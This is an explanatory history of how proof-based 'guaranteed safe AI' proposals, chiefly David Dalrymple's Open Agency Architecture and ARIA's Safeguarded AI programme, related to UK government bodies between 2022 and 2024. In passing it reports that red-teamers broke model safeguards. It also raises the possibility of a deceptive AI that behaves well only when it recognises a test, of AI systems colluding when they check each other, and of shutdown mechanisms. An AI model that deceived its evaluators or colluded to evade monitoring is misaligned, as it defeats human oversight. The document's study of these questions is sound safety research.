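# How guaranteed-safe AI ideas entered UK government circles, 2022–2024

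## What was proposed, and which parts of government it could reach

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematical proof to keep artificial intelligence within limits. Engineers would model how an AI system affects its surroundings, state which effects people will accept, and prove that the system stays within those limits. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, published a plan of this kind on an internet forum in December 2022. By 2024 it had grown into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research.

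Other parts of the British state were working on AI safety in the same months, but had chosen a different method. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team created in 2023 to study the most capable AI models, set out to test what those models could do. So did the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which replaced it that November during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The claim that guaranteed safe AI "entered government" is therefore ambiguous, because it entered one public body and any connection to the others has to be established separately.

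### A proof about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a group of research agendas that already existed, so the term fits the 2022 plan only in retrospect. These agendas all involve a guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It is needed because the things people want to rule out are mostly outcomes. A rule that a controller must never send a certain command concerns only the controller's output, so an engineer can check it without knowing anything about the world. To check a rule against blackouts, someone must first describe what each command does to the grid. The description can leave out anything that doesn't bear on the rule. It can also be a set of models. Davidad's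 2022 plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, dealt with uncertainty this way, using ranges of probabilities where a single figure would imply too much certainty.

The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI system never take an action that might plausibly cause harm to a human, but concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. If no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several at once. They also want society to decide, ideally by collective deliberation, how much risk the specification should allow.

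The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. It produces a proof certificate, which a simple, trusted program can check. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, just as a sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to mark. davidad relied on this difference when he argued that highly capable AI could speed up verification, provided that it affected only how much effort the work took and never its correctness. When nobody can find a full proof, the definition also allows weaker results, such as an upper bound on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

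Suppose, for example, that an AI system manages a town's electricity supply. The only assumption about demand in its world model is that it never exceeds 110 megawatts (MW). The controller can supply up to 108 MW, and the safety specification allows a shortfall of up to 5 MW. The largest possible shortfall in the model is 110 − 108 = 2 MW, which is within the limit, so the proof succeeds. The proof covers every level of demand that the model permits, including levels that the town has never seen and no tester has tried.

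Now suppose demand reaches 120 MW on a freezing evening. The shortfall is 12 MW, more than twice what the specification allows. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the model it relies on doesn't match what happened. In this field, "guaranteed" always means only that the system will stay within its limits if its surroundings behave as the model describes.

How much this matters depends on the margin. With 108 MW of supply and 5 MW of permitted shortfall, the proof would hold for any ceiling on demand up to 113 MW, so the engineers could have been wrong by 3 MW without breaching the limit. If they had cautiously set the ceiling at 115 MW, the worst shortfall would have been 7 MW and the proof would have failed. They would then have had to find more supply or argue for a looser limit. Dalrymple and colleagues call for this caution in their definition, which requires the world model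 to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. For a town's electricity, engineers can do this by reading the records and adding an allowance. For an AI system at work among people and markets, merely listing the relevant effects looks much harder, and much of the doubt about the whole approach concerns this step.

Proponents reply that proofs in cryptography and aircraft control also rest on assumptions, and people rely on them. They add that operators can watch for signs that the model has failed. An alarm at 110 MW would leave a 3 MW margin before the shortfall passed its limit, perhaps allowing enough time to switch the system into a safe mode. But an alarm would not help with a bad specification. If the whole 2 MW shortfall fell on a hospital, the proof would still hold, because the specification limited only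 the size of the shortfall.

### Proof and testing

This kind of proof is part of formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to show that a system has a stated property in every case that a model covers. An evaluator instead runs the actual system on a sample of cases to estimate what it can do or how often it acts unsafely. For the electricity controller, that might mean replaying a thousand past evenings and counting the shortfalls. A clean record would be good evidence about similar evenings but weak evidence about the freezing one. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car. A million miles without intervention suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave the same way around the car. They also note that users found ways past ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months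 of evaluation.

Evaluations provide information about a real system whose abilities nobody wrote down in advance. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described its main techniques. Its staff put sets of questions to models and compare the answers. They also use red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model and try to break its safeguards. Other studies test whether a model helps an ill-intentioned person more than a web search would, and others test AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. The Institute's researchers found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In another exercise, with the firm Faculty AI, basic prompting immediately broke a model's safeguards. One successful attack shows that the safeguards can be broken, whereas a hundred failed attempts would have been much weaker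 evidence that they were secure. The testers needed only access to the models, while a verifier cannot start until somebody has written a world model and a specification.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) acknowledged in its 2023 policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that evaluations may not reveal the full limits of a system's capabilities or assure anyone that its safeguards work. The Institute would not aim to designate any system "safe", but DSIT expected evaluations to inform decisions and give early warning of the most concerning risks. Dalrymple and colleagues had a fairly similar view of testing's weaknesses, but argued that more dangerous systems will need guarantees relative to a model, partly because a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only there. They accept that a case for a system's safety can combine experiment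 with theory. davidad had been blunter in 2022, when he compared ordinary software debugging to a game of "whack-a-mole".

### The bodies and how they related

"Whitehall" refers to the ministers, departments and civil servants of British central government. The two parts relevant here are Number 10, the office of the Prime Minister, and DSIT, the department responsible for science. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave the Taskforce its mission. The government created DSIT in February 2023 by splitting the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), as Research Professional News reported in *Framework agreement sets out funder's relationship to parent department*. ARIA and the Taskforce both answered to DSIT, but on very different terms.

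ARIA operated at arm's length from government. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which created it, provides that it is not a servant or agent of the Crown. From the beginning, BEIS's *ARIA independence agreement* limited the Secretary of State to essential functions such as funding, necessary appointments and national security. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) carried this arrangement over to the new department. Under the agreement, ARIA chooses its own programmes, and people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects to fund. ARIA had to clear one business case with the Treasury for the whole of its first multi-year settlement, and no further ones with the Treasury or DSIT.

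ARIA's chief executive presents DSIT with a three-year strategy and an annual corporate plan. The agency also agrees to show the department announcements involving significant programme funding before they are made, so that the two can plan jointly and ministers can take part if they wish. ARIA still chooses the programmes. Its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes influence harder to trace afterwards. Members of the public can ask DSIT for what it holds about ARIA but have no such right to ARIA's own papers.

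The Taskforce, by contrast, sat inside DSIT, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the DSIT Secretary of State. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government but said it followed the same rules as the rest of government. DSIT's most senior official was responsible for its money, DSIT ministers were accountable for it to Parliament, and the Treasury's usual spending controls applied. The government had set aside £100 million for it, at first under the name Foundation Model Taskforce. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI.

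AISI continued the Taskforce under another name, with the same research team and chair, and remained within DSIT. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as putting the Taskforce on a permanent footing. Its remit was slightly wider than testing. DSIT also wanted it to carry out foundational safety research, including promising work that others had neglected, so a proposal for proof-based safety could in principle have qualified. However, none of the examples DSIT listed, which included emergent capabilities, synthetic data and the filter bubbles of personalised assistants, involved a world model or a proof. AISI was not a regulator and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model, so it could not have required a company to supply a proof certificate even if Dalrymple had fully persuaded it.

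Several of these names are now out of date. The Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved the Institute to the centre of government. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the Institute falls under the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. ARIA's parent is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

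Anyone promoting an unusual research idea to ARIA in 2023 only had to persuade the agency that it was worth the risk of funding. At the Taskforce, the idea would have had to become the working method of a team that the Prime Minister had asked for evaluations, with a summit weeks away. ARIA's funding is therefore good evidence of what ARIA thought of guaranteed safe AI, but not of what anyone in Whitehall thought.

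### The order of events

Dates can rule out some accounts of how the ideas spread, but a few of the dates need careful handling. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, a follow-up post from May 2023, dates Dalrymple's proposal to December 2022. The section of the Act that established ARIA took effect eleven months after the Act became law, according to the commencement notes published by the UK Parliament (2022).

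ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023) announced the first eight programme directors, the scientists and engineers whom ARIA hires to design research programmes and direct their budgets. It gives a starting month for seven of them but not for Dalrymple, who may already have started. The date of the programme thesis, the public document in which a director sets out what ARIA will fund and why, comes from *Open Agency Architecture*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum.

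| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | The ARIA Act receives Royal Assent | UK Parliament |
| December 2022 | Dalrymple publishes his Open Agency Architecture | *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* |
| 25 January 2023 | The section establishing ARIA comes into force | UK Parliament |
| February 2023 | The government creates DSIT, which becomes ARIA's parent department | Research Professional News |
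| April 2023 | The Prime Minister and Technology Secretary announce the Taskforce | DSIT |
| 7 September 2023 | The Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes its first progress report | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 11 September 2023 | ARIA names Dalrymple as a programme director | ARIA |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park; AISI launches on the second day | UK government |
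| 1 February 2024 | Date of Dalrymple's programme thesis for Safeguarded AI | *Open Agency Architecture* |
| 9 February 2024 | AISI publishes its approach to evaluations | AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appears | Dalrymple and colleagues |

The ARIA Act became law about ten months before Dalrymple published the plan that ARIA later funded, so Parliament cannot have had this programme in mind when it created the agency. ARIA had chosen Dalrymple by 11 September 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, so nothing said there can explain the appointment.

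Some influence was still possible despite both facts. ARIA came into legal existence only after the plan was public, so the people who recruited its first directors could have read it. By the time ARIA announced who would run the programme, preparations for the summit were well under way, and the Frontier AI Taskforce was recruiting researchers and partners for them. The programme thesis followed the summit by three months, so Bletchley could have affected how ARIA described or justified the programme, though not whom it hired to run it. Matt Clifford also chaired ARIA while serving as vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. This overlap is a reason to look for contact between the two bodies, but it does not show that ideas passed from one to the other.

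A single path from an online forum into Whitehall is therefore only one possibility and, given these dates, perhaps not the most likely. The statute, Dalrymple's hiring, the Taskforce and the summit may have been parallel routes that involved some of the same people but brought in different ideas. Each needs to be checked against its own documents.

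## How the 2022 Act let ARIA's programme directors choose what to fund

ARIA was modelled on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, which the US government set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. ARPA hired technical experts for a few years at a time and let them spend money quickly on ideas that might well fail. One of those ideas became ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Dominic Cummings, who became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2019, wanted a British version. He and the ministers who later took the plan through Parliament left open what the new agency should research.

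### From a manifesto promise to an Act

Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA* is an interview with James Phillips, a neuroscientist who became Johnson's science and technology adviser. Phillips recalled that a British ARPA was one of four demands Cummings made before agreeing to work for Johnson. The Conservatives then included £800 million for a "high-risk, high-reward" agency in their 2019 manifesto. Phillips found the phrase very useful because, when someone in a meeting objected that a proposal was risky, he could reply that the party had promised risk in its manifesto.

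Phillips arrived at Number 10 in April 2020, during the first lockdown and a few months after finishing his PhD. Twice a week he and Cummings met in the Cabinet Room with the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, the head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the main public research funder) and several officials. They used the pandemic as a test case for the rules they were drafting for ARIA. Phillips had spent months trying to convince officials that rapid Covid tests were worth buying even though they missed more infections than laboratory tests, so the group asked whether the rules would let ARIA buy such tests, assemble the right experts and run a trial quickly.

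Phillips and his colleagues also reversed the usual order of setting up a public body. Whitehall normally writes a detailed business case covering years of activity, then looks for someone to run it. They wanted to find the leaders first and leave the programmes, hiring and procurement to them. Phillips called the result an "empty business case". He was describing his own success several years later, and he acknowledged that people had been suggesting a British ARPA for decades. But the Act also lacks a detailed plan of activity, which supports his description.

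The March 2020 Budget confirmed the £800 million, according to a UK government policy statement, and ministers introduced the bill a year later, after Cummings had left. Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, called the bill "an orphan piece of legislation" in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2021). Lord Lansley, a Conservative, admitted that he had half expected a Cummings vanity project. In one of the last disputes, the Lords wanted ARIA to take a stake in any business or project it funded, but the Commons removed that requirement by 304 votes to 208, according to City A.M.'s *Equity interest requirement removed from new £800m taxpayer-funded research agency*. The bill received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022.

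### What the Act provides

Under the 2022 Act, ARIA may carry out research, develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and share what it learns, or pay others to do so. "Research" covers any science or technology, including the social sciences. ARIA can give grants, loans and prizes, and can invest in companies. It can spend money abroad, although it must consider the desirability of benefiting the United Kingdom through growth, innovation or a better quality of life. These terms are broad enough to cover a programme on mathematical proof and AI, as well as almost any other scientific proposal.

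Section 3, on "tolerance to failure", allows but does not require ARIA to give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that carries a high risk of failing. Its main use has probably been to help ARIA defend risky funding decisions. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, said in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that having the appetite for risk written into law was extremely helpful, including in dealings with the National Audit Office, which examines ARIA's accounts. An auditor who finds that a programme produced nothing useful still has to consider that Parliament accepted that possibility.

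The Act's fourteen sections do not mention programme directors. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) refer to them by an earlier name, programme managers. The department expected ARIA to adopt several features of the ARPA model, including "significant autonomy" for these managers. Schedule 1 of the Act makes this legally possible by letting ARIA delegate its functions to individual members of staff. The Act left ARIA free to let directors choose what to fund or to give those decisions to a committee, and it gave ministers little power to choose instead.

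Ministers kept control mainly over appointments and money. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other non-executive members of the board, and appointed the first chief executive. The government's Chief Scientific Adviser also has a seat. The chair appoints later chief executives and the other executive members, and the Secretary of State can refuse consent to these appointments only on national security grounds. Lord Callanan, the minister who took the bill through the Lords, told peers that the Secretary of State would have no specific power to direct ARIA's spending and no power to demand a strategy. ARIA now presents a strategy to its parent department under the later framework agreement. George Freeman, another minister, said the government had structured ARIA to avoid "meddling Ministers, even those with a good idea" (quoted in Redwood, *My intervention in the Advanced Research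 and Invention Agency Bill debate*).

The widest exception is national security. A minister can direct ARIA to do or stop doing something if they consider it "necessary or expedient" in the interests of national security, and ARIA must obey. BEIS gave the example of an order to end a particular partnership. Research Professional News reported that Chi Onwurah, then Labour's shadow science minister, objected to the clause in committee, but MPs rejected the opposition's amendments. A minister could fairly easily make a security case for intervening in research on powerful AI systems. Nothing that Clifford or Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, told MPs in 2025 suggests that any minister had tried to do so.

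The Act allows the Secretary of State to make grants to ARIA and attach conditions to them, but it does not specify an amount. The £800 million was a political commitment, which the government repeated in its 2020 and 2021 spending reviews. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that only £500 million of it fell within the spending period then under discussion. A hostile government could therefore have withheld money from ARIA well before it could dissolve the agency, which the Act does not allow until February 2032, ten years after it passed. Phillips remembered the dissolution clause as letting a minister close ARIA by signing a piece of paper, but the minister would first have to consult ARIA and win a vote in each House.

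### Whether AI safety came up

Some researchers who worried about AI tried to influence the agency before the bill existed. In April 2020, the Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the government's plans, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee parliamentary inquiry on an ARPA-style* (2020). Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton were among those who sent evidence, which they wrote after the government published its research roadmap that July. They came from two university centres that study catastrophic risks, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

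Bostrom and colleagues wanted the agency to focus on risks from AI, biological risks and better forecasting. Their list of suitable AI projects included formal verification, which they thought would be important wherever an AI system's failure could endanger people. They also asked for better ways to test and evaluate deep learning systems, which learn from data and which traditional methods generally could not assure. Their document therefore already included both of the approaches that ARIA and the Taskforce would separately pursue in 2023. They also recommended that programme managers serve for three to five years and have sole responsibility for funding decisions.

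There is only weak evidence that Safeguarded AI originated in the submission. Formal verification takes up three sentences in a long document that also covers face masks, supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. The advice about programme managers followed DARPA's practice, which Phillips and Cummings had been studying for years, and the Act adopted none of the proposed focus areas. The submission does show that formal verification of AI had been proposed to a parliamentary committee as work for the new agency about two years before Dalrymple published his plan.

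When Parliament debated the bill, MPs broadly welcomed the agency but were concerned about its mandate and its exemption from freedom of information law, according to the House of Lords Library's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*. None of the amendments MPs considered on 7 June 2021 concerned AI. They dealt with human rights, health research, net zero, public contracts and appointments, as recorded in the House of Commons' *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021). In the Lords, Clement-Jones and Lansley talked about AI as an opportunity rather than a danger. Clement-Jones mentioned it as a field in which British research was strong, and Lansley as one from which ARIA might attract the world's best researchers.

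The argument over whether ARIA should have a set mission mattered more for AI safety than any of these remarks. Stephen Flynn of the Scottish National Party wanted ARIA to concentrate on climate change. One amendment would have required it, for its first ten years, to have regard to a core mission of supporting the net zero target. Theresa May, who had put that target into law as Prime Minister, replied that plenty of people were already working on it and that ARIA should be free to look more widely. Lord Bethell, a former health minister, supported the bill but wanted the agency to organise its work around a few clear social problems, because during the pandemic he had got better results from published requirements than from general appeals for help.

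The government resisted all this. Callanan said that ARIA's purpose was to change how research was funded, not to invest in particular topics. Phillips later gave a similar reason, saying that if ministers had known what the mission should be, they could have given it to UKRI. Had the net zero amendment passed, Dalrymple would have had to explain how proofs about AI systems helped cut carbon emissions. He might have managed it, perhaps by citing uses in electricity grids, but the programme would have been harder to justify.

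### The argument over freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to bodies that its first schedule covers, and the government deliberately left ARIA out. Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2021) records that Onwurah proposed in committee to add ARIA to the schedule. The ARIA Act does treat the agency as a public authority for other purposes, including tax and data protection.

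Callanan's defence was that ARIA would be small, and that people hired for their ideas should not spend their time handling information requests. He added that ARIA would still publish annual reports and audited accounts, and would have reason to be open because it needed to attract collaborators. Virginia Crosbie, a Conservative MP, said in Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021) that UKRI received more than 300 requests a year and employed a team to deal with them. UKRI's head, Ottoline Leyser, had told the committee that it was happy to answer requests but that the administrative burden was a matter of judgement.

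Opponents of the exemption also cited request numbers, with Flynn telling the House of Commons that DARPA, a vastly larger organisation, dealt with about 40. Flynn also linked secrecy to cronyism, after a year in which the government had faced criticism over pandemic contracts. Clement-Jones cited the Information Commissioner's Office, the information rights regulator, which warned that the exemption would weaken trust in ARIA and that the law already protected legitimate interests in confidentiality. Davies noted that the government had promised an agency that would "proactively provide information about its activities", and added, "except when people ask". Outside Parliament, the News Media Association's *NMA Calls On Peers To Bring ARIA Into FOI* announced a joint appeal with the Campaign for Freedom of Information.

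The opponents had the better case on the administrative burden. UKRI spends far more than ARIA, so its 300 requests are a poor guide to how many ARIA would have received. If DARPA's 40 was an annual figure, a similar number would have meant less than one request a week. The opponents would have found it harder to answer the argument that directors might take fewer risks if critics could obtain their early doubts and discarded plans, but Callanan did not make it.

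MPs voted down the changes on transparency and mission in June, Research Professional News (2021) reported. In a closer vote on 14 December 2021, peers voted 134 to 126 against an amendment to bring ARIA under the law, according to UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021).

### From a director's idea to a grant

Gur and Clifford explained to MPs in September 2025 how ARIA works. Gur had been chief executive throughout, so he was describing his own decisions, though he had an obvious interest in presenting them well.

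ARIA recruits directors in groups through open competitions, the first in 2023. Directors serve for three to five years. Gur said he looked for technical depth, independence and a willingness to change one's mind. Clifford compared the job to a mixture of chief executive, venture capitalist and lead scientist. ARIA told its second group of directors to develop at least one new idea before pursuing the ideas they arrived with. Gur did not say whether the first group, which included Dalrymple, received the same instruction.

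A new director begins by talking to researchers and defining an "opportunity space", a broad area that looks important and under-explored. The director then writes a programme thesis, which proposes something more specific within that space. One director's space was engineering how living things use energy, and his thesis was about altering the genes of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. ARIA publishes the thesis and invites comments through an online form. The comments don't bind the director but can change the programme. After feedback on a plan to study ways of cooling the climate, the director added an outside oversight committee and rules on which experiments were allowed.

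The director then asks for a budget and authority to launch, and has to address the social and ethical questions the work raises. Gur decided whether to approve each programme. In 2025 he had six or seven coming up for approval and expected to turn down at least one. Once a programme is funded, the director invites proposals and takes advice from outside reviewers, but can overrule them. Gur recalled a director choosing a junior researcher's idea over a famous scientist's because it fitted the thesis better. The director reviews the projects every quarter. Within six months, the first director to launch a programme had moved to shut down two of his projects.

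| Stage | Who decides | Where ministers and officials come in |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a director | ARIA | The Secretary of State must consent to staff pay and terms, but does not choose the person |
| Opportunity space and thesis | The director drafts them and ARIA publishes them | They can comment, as anyone can |
| Programme budget | The chief executive | They have no approval role |
| Individual projects | The director, with the chief executive's approval | They have no approval role |
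| Drawing the money | ARIA and DSIT finance staff | Officials hear what the money is for, but do not review the programmes |

At first, the chief executive seems to have blocked very little. Clifford told the committee that he had once feared the first eight directors would produce only four programmes, but that all eight had produced one. The process did have some effect, since some ideas changed a great deal along the way. Still, anyone ARIA hired in that first group was very likely to end up with a programme of some kind. For guaranteed safe AI, choosing Dalrymple was therefore probably a bigger decision than later approving his budget.

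Clifford said that ARIA's board, where the Chief Scientific Adviser sits, stays out of individual programmes and projects. It discusses how much risk the agency should take overall. Gur and his finance chief also met a senior DSIT official every month or two, and ARIA's chief of staff was in regular touch with the DSIT team responsible for the agency. Officials could have praised or questioned a programme in these conversations, but they had no formal means of blocking it.

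### What MPs questioned in 2025

Kit Malthouse, a Conservative former minister, doubted that ARIA could receive its money so freely. In his experience, departments supervised public bodies most closely when those bodies drew down their funds. Clifford cited ARIA's single business case and its extensive early negotiations with the Treasury. Gur described the later contacts as conversations between finance teams. Malthouse pointed out that the Treasury might not have used its influence yet, and Clifford's answer partly supported him. Clifford said the arrangement had worked because civil servants respected the spirit of the Act as well as its letter. ARIA's independence therefore depended partly on their attitude, and could weaken even if the Act stayed the same.

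Malthouse also asked what prevented a director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. ARIA had rules on conflicts of interest during employment, but no policy yet on departures. Gur hoped to take one to the board about four weeks later.

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether the climate programme's oversight committee could stop the work. Gur said it could not, although its members could voice concerns publicly without permission. He thought giving committees the final decision would make the research more cautious and less varied. Gardner understood the reasoning but said people in AI ethics favour a definite point at which somebody can say no, a power the chief executive holds at ARIA. She also worried that three-year funding was too short for the ambitions ARIA described. Steve Race, another Labour MP, objected that more than half of the money went to London and the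 south-east.

When Gardner asked about AI assurance, Gur brought up Dalrymple's programme. He credited Dalrymple with noticing that mathematicians working on formal proof rarely overlapped with AI researchers, and did not mention any request from government. This account fits the process Gur and Clifford had described, though a chief executive proud of his agency's independence would be likely to give such an account.

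### What historians can and cannot obtain

Onwurah, by then chair of the committee, raised freedom of information again and noted that DARPA was subject to it. Clifford answered that ARIA was "building in public", and that an agency covered by the law but less open in practice would be worse. ARIA does publish a good deal, including the thesis, proposals and contracts for its climate programme.

But ARIA decides what to publish, and a finished thesis contains little of the discussion behind it. A historian of Safeguarded AI might want the interview notes from Dalrymple's recruitment, the drafts that colleagues criticised, or the questions Gur asked before approving the budget, but the exemption prevents access to all of these. DSIT's files may be a poor substitute, because if the department's routine dealings with ARIA were mainly about finance, it may hold little about why one programme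 went ahead and another did not.

Some of this material may become available eventually, because the Act made ARIA's papers public records from the agency's first day. For now, anyone studying 2022 to 2024 has to rely on what ARIA chose to release, what other bodies hold and what the participants remember. If a minister privately pressured ARIA about an AI programme, the published documents would probably not show it.

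## How one researcher's plan became an ARIA post, 2022–2023

When ARIA began looking for its first programme directors in January 2023, David Dalrymple was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked half-time for Protocol Labs, the company behind the cryptocurrency Filecoin. His plan, the Open Agency Architecture, had been online for about a month, with a warning that it was an early draft. ARIA had hired him by September.

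### Dalrymple before ARIA

Dalrymple states in his CV that he earned a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at 16, making him the youngest person to earn a graduate degree there. He began doctorates at MIT and Harvard but completed neither. The Google co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel each gave him a personal grant for independent research. He used Thiel's money to coordinate laboratories in three cities that were trying to simulate a tiny worm's whole nervous system. He worked as a software engineer at Twitter in 2014. The next year he took a summer fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, where he "caught up on AI safety".

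At Protocol Labs, Dalrymple helped invent Filecoin, which lets strangers store data for one another. Customers need some assurance that the stranger really has their data. The company's staff profile, *David Dalrymple*, lists a 2017 report on one solution, in which the supplier produces a proof that it has made a separate physical copy and the customer's side checks the proof. The safety plan has a similar structure, with a powerful AI system in place of the untrusted supplier, although Dalrymple may not have got the idea from this work. The profile also calls him a frequent visitor to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, so he probably knew people at the Oxford institute before he became a fellow in 2021.

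He went there to work on metaethics, particularly on whether there are moral truths with which an AI system could be aligned. He then turned to safety engineering. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, part of his pessimism came from AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go without studying human play and became extremely capable without acquiring any human values. Members of the institute had recommended formal verification to MPs in 2020, before his fellowship, and there is no sign that he was involved.

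### What he took from Eric Drexler

Dalrymple borrowed the name of his plan, and many of its broad ideas, from Eric Drexler, another Oxford researcher. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in secret and then acts. He proposed something closer to a well-run organisation. Some AI systems would suggest plans and others would criticise them. Separate systems would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while others monitored the results. To build a factory, for example, one model might draft twenty designs. The organisation would discard nineteen, and the model that drafted them need not take part in construction.

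Drexler expected this separation to make imperfect safety techniques more effective and their failures less serious. Plans would have to be written out for other systems to follow, so people could read them too. None of this required a mathematical proof. One commenter objected that a group of mostly well-behaved systems could still go wrong, for instance if each one competed for a larger budget. davidad found Drexler's argument that collusion could be avoided convincing, but thought it depended on careful design and a large number of systems. If only two AI systems checked each other, he expected collusion to become almost certain as they grew more capable.

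His own addition was to make the organisation plan inside a formal model of the world and deploy nothing without a proof.

### From a world model to a limited deployment

Few people could follow the 2022 post. The most accessible account from the period is *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Kolly and Segerie published in April 2023. Dalrymple proofread it and wrote much of its annex. One of the two co-authors later recalled skimming the 2022 post for fifteen minutes, deciding the plan could never work, and then reconsidering.

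The plan's AI system would help to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. The system would need to be powerful enough to change the world's situation, and Kolly and Segerie gave "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as examples of what people might use it for. In this form, the plan used little of the language of government AI policy.

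Work would begin with the world model. AI systems approaching human-level general ability would go through about two million scientific papers and turn the relevant knowledge into formal descriptions, which experts would check line by line. The model would operate at several scales. It could ignore chemistry for a robot working in an ordinary room, for example, but would have to cover the risk of an explosion if the robot were running a chemistry experiment.

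Because scientific theories conflict, and some risks have no known probability, the result would be a collection of models. Suppose that under three of these models, the chance that a policy causes a flood is 1%, 2% and 6%. To average these figures, someone would have to judge how likely each model is to be right. Dalrymple wanted to avoid that judgement by assessing the policy by the worst figure, 6%. The mathematics for this, infra-Bayesianism, extends ordinary probability theory to sets of probability distributions.

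Other AI systems, called "elicitors", would help people express what they wanted in the language of the model. Some would look for situations that satisfied every stated wish but that people would still hate, so that people could add the missing rule. Most rules would be prohibitions, and Dalrymple hoped to write many of them as boundaries that the AI system must not cross, such as one around a person's body. He accepted the odd consequence that the system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

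Developers would then train a policy, a neural network that chooses actions, by trial and error inside the world model. A model checker, software that works through the behaviour a model allows, would try to prove an upper limit on the policy's chance of breaking the rules. There would be several candidate policies, because people want different things. A "bargaining solver" would calculate how well each policy served each group and propose a compromise. The groups' representatives would review the proposal before anyone used it, with help from more familiar methods such as red-teaming.

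Once deployed, the main policy would give narrow tasks to smaller AI agents. The policy and the agents would all have time limits, and Kolly and Segerie's examples were a week for the policy and a minute for an agent. The system would learn these limits through rewards in training. Suppose an agent earns one point for each minute of useful work up to an hour, and loses one point for each minute after that. It scores 60 by stopping on time and only 30 by continuing for another half-hour, so training favours agents that stop. Dalrymple called this a shutdown timer and conceded that it could not replace a shutdown button, because nobody could use it to stop the system early.

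### The hypotheses and the objections to them

davidad listed the assumptions behind all this as hypotheses, and claimed that if any of them failed, people would find out before deployment. The attempt would then be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the proof itself, because a missing proof is obvious and nobody would deploy the policy. It is less convincing for the world model and the rules, which can be wrong even when the proof is valid.

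The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people and AI systems could build a world model accurate enough for the task, and that human experts could collectively understand it. Kolly and Segerie had doubts about both parts. Much scientific knowledge isn't in a form that a computer can use, and it was unclear how much of the biosphere and human society the model would have to include. As far as they knew, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. The experts checking the model might not understand its mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, estimated that only three people in the world fully understood the posts that introduced it.

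Dalrymple replied that the model would need to cover quantum chemistry and everything above that scale, but would not need a unified theory of physics, because the checker would reject any policy that might interfere with a particle accelerator. He agreed that this would be one of the largest scientific projects ever attempted, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer who commented later under Kolly and Segerie's post found that very implausible. The reviewer doubted that the method could produce even a provably safe robot factory, and thought AI systems would have to manage at least that much to be useful.

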